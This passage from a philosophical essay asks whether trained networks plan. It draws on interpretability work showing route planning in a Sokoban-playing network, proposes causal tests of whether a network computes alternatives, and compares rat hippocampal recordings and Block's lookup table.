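In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a system as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence what it does. They studied a network trained to play Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The game is suited to studying planning because a careless push can leave a box stuck and make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had given the network a model of the game or a search procedure.

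The researchers could read predictions from the network's activity about whether it would push a box from each square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network started with a promising route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The researchers could also steer the network's behaviour by changing its internal plans.

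This is closer to Salamon's description than the chess results are, because the network revises a plan after finding a problem with it. But the evidence comes from one network in a simple game, and the researchers had to guess in advance which expectations to look for. They might miss planning in a network that used terms nobody had thought of.

### What would settle the matter

The best evidence on whether a trained network computes alternatives would come from a map showing which parts represent each alternative and which represent its estimated results. Researchers would need to fix the map before using it on new situations, so that they couldn't keep adjusting it as we have to with Putnam's rock. They would then change one estimate at a time and see whether the choice changed as predicted, both in ordinary decisions and in puzzles that favour planning. If the predictions held, it would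 be hard to deny that the network computes alternatives. If the predictions kept failing for every map anyone tried, while a large set of unrelated rules explained the choices well, this would be good evidence that it doesn't.

The same tests make sense for brains but are harder to carry out. In 2007, the neuroscientists Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded cells that represent a rat's position in a maze. When a rat paused at a fork, the cells sometimes represented positions ahead of it, first down one branch and then down the other, as if the rat were considering each. This fits McCarthy's suggestion about the frog and the flies. But the recordings alone don't show that this activity caused the rat's choice. To show that, researchers would have to alter what the cells represent about one branch and find that the rat's choice changes accordingly.

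We already know everything about how Block's table works, so none of this would settle whether it is an agent. That disagreement is about which features we want the word "agent" to describe. People can consistently say that the table has goals if they care only about prediction, or that it doesn't if they care about deliberation.

But even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to look inside real systems. We stipulated that the two robots had the same policy, but we could never establish this by watching them. At a billion tests a second, checking all 20-step histories would take thousands of years. We see a small sample of what a system does and have to guess the rest. If we know a robot compares travel times, we can predict what it will do when someone builds a new ramp. If it only has a table that someone filled in last year, we should expect it to keep using the old ramp.
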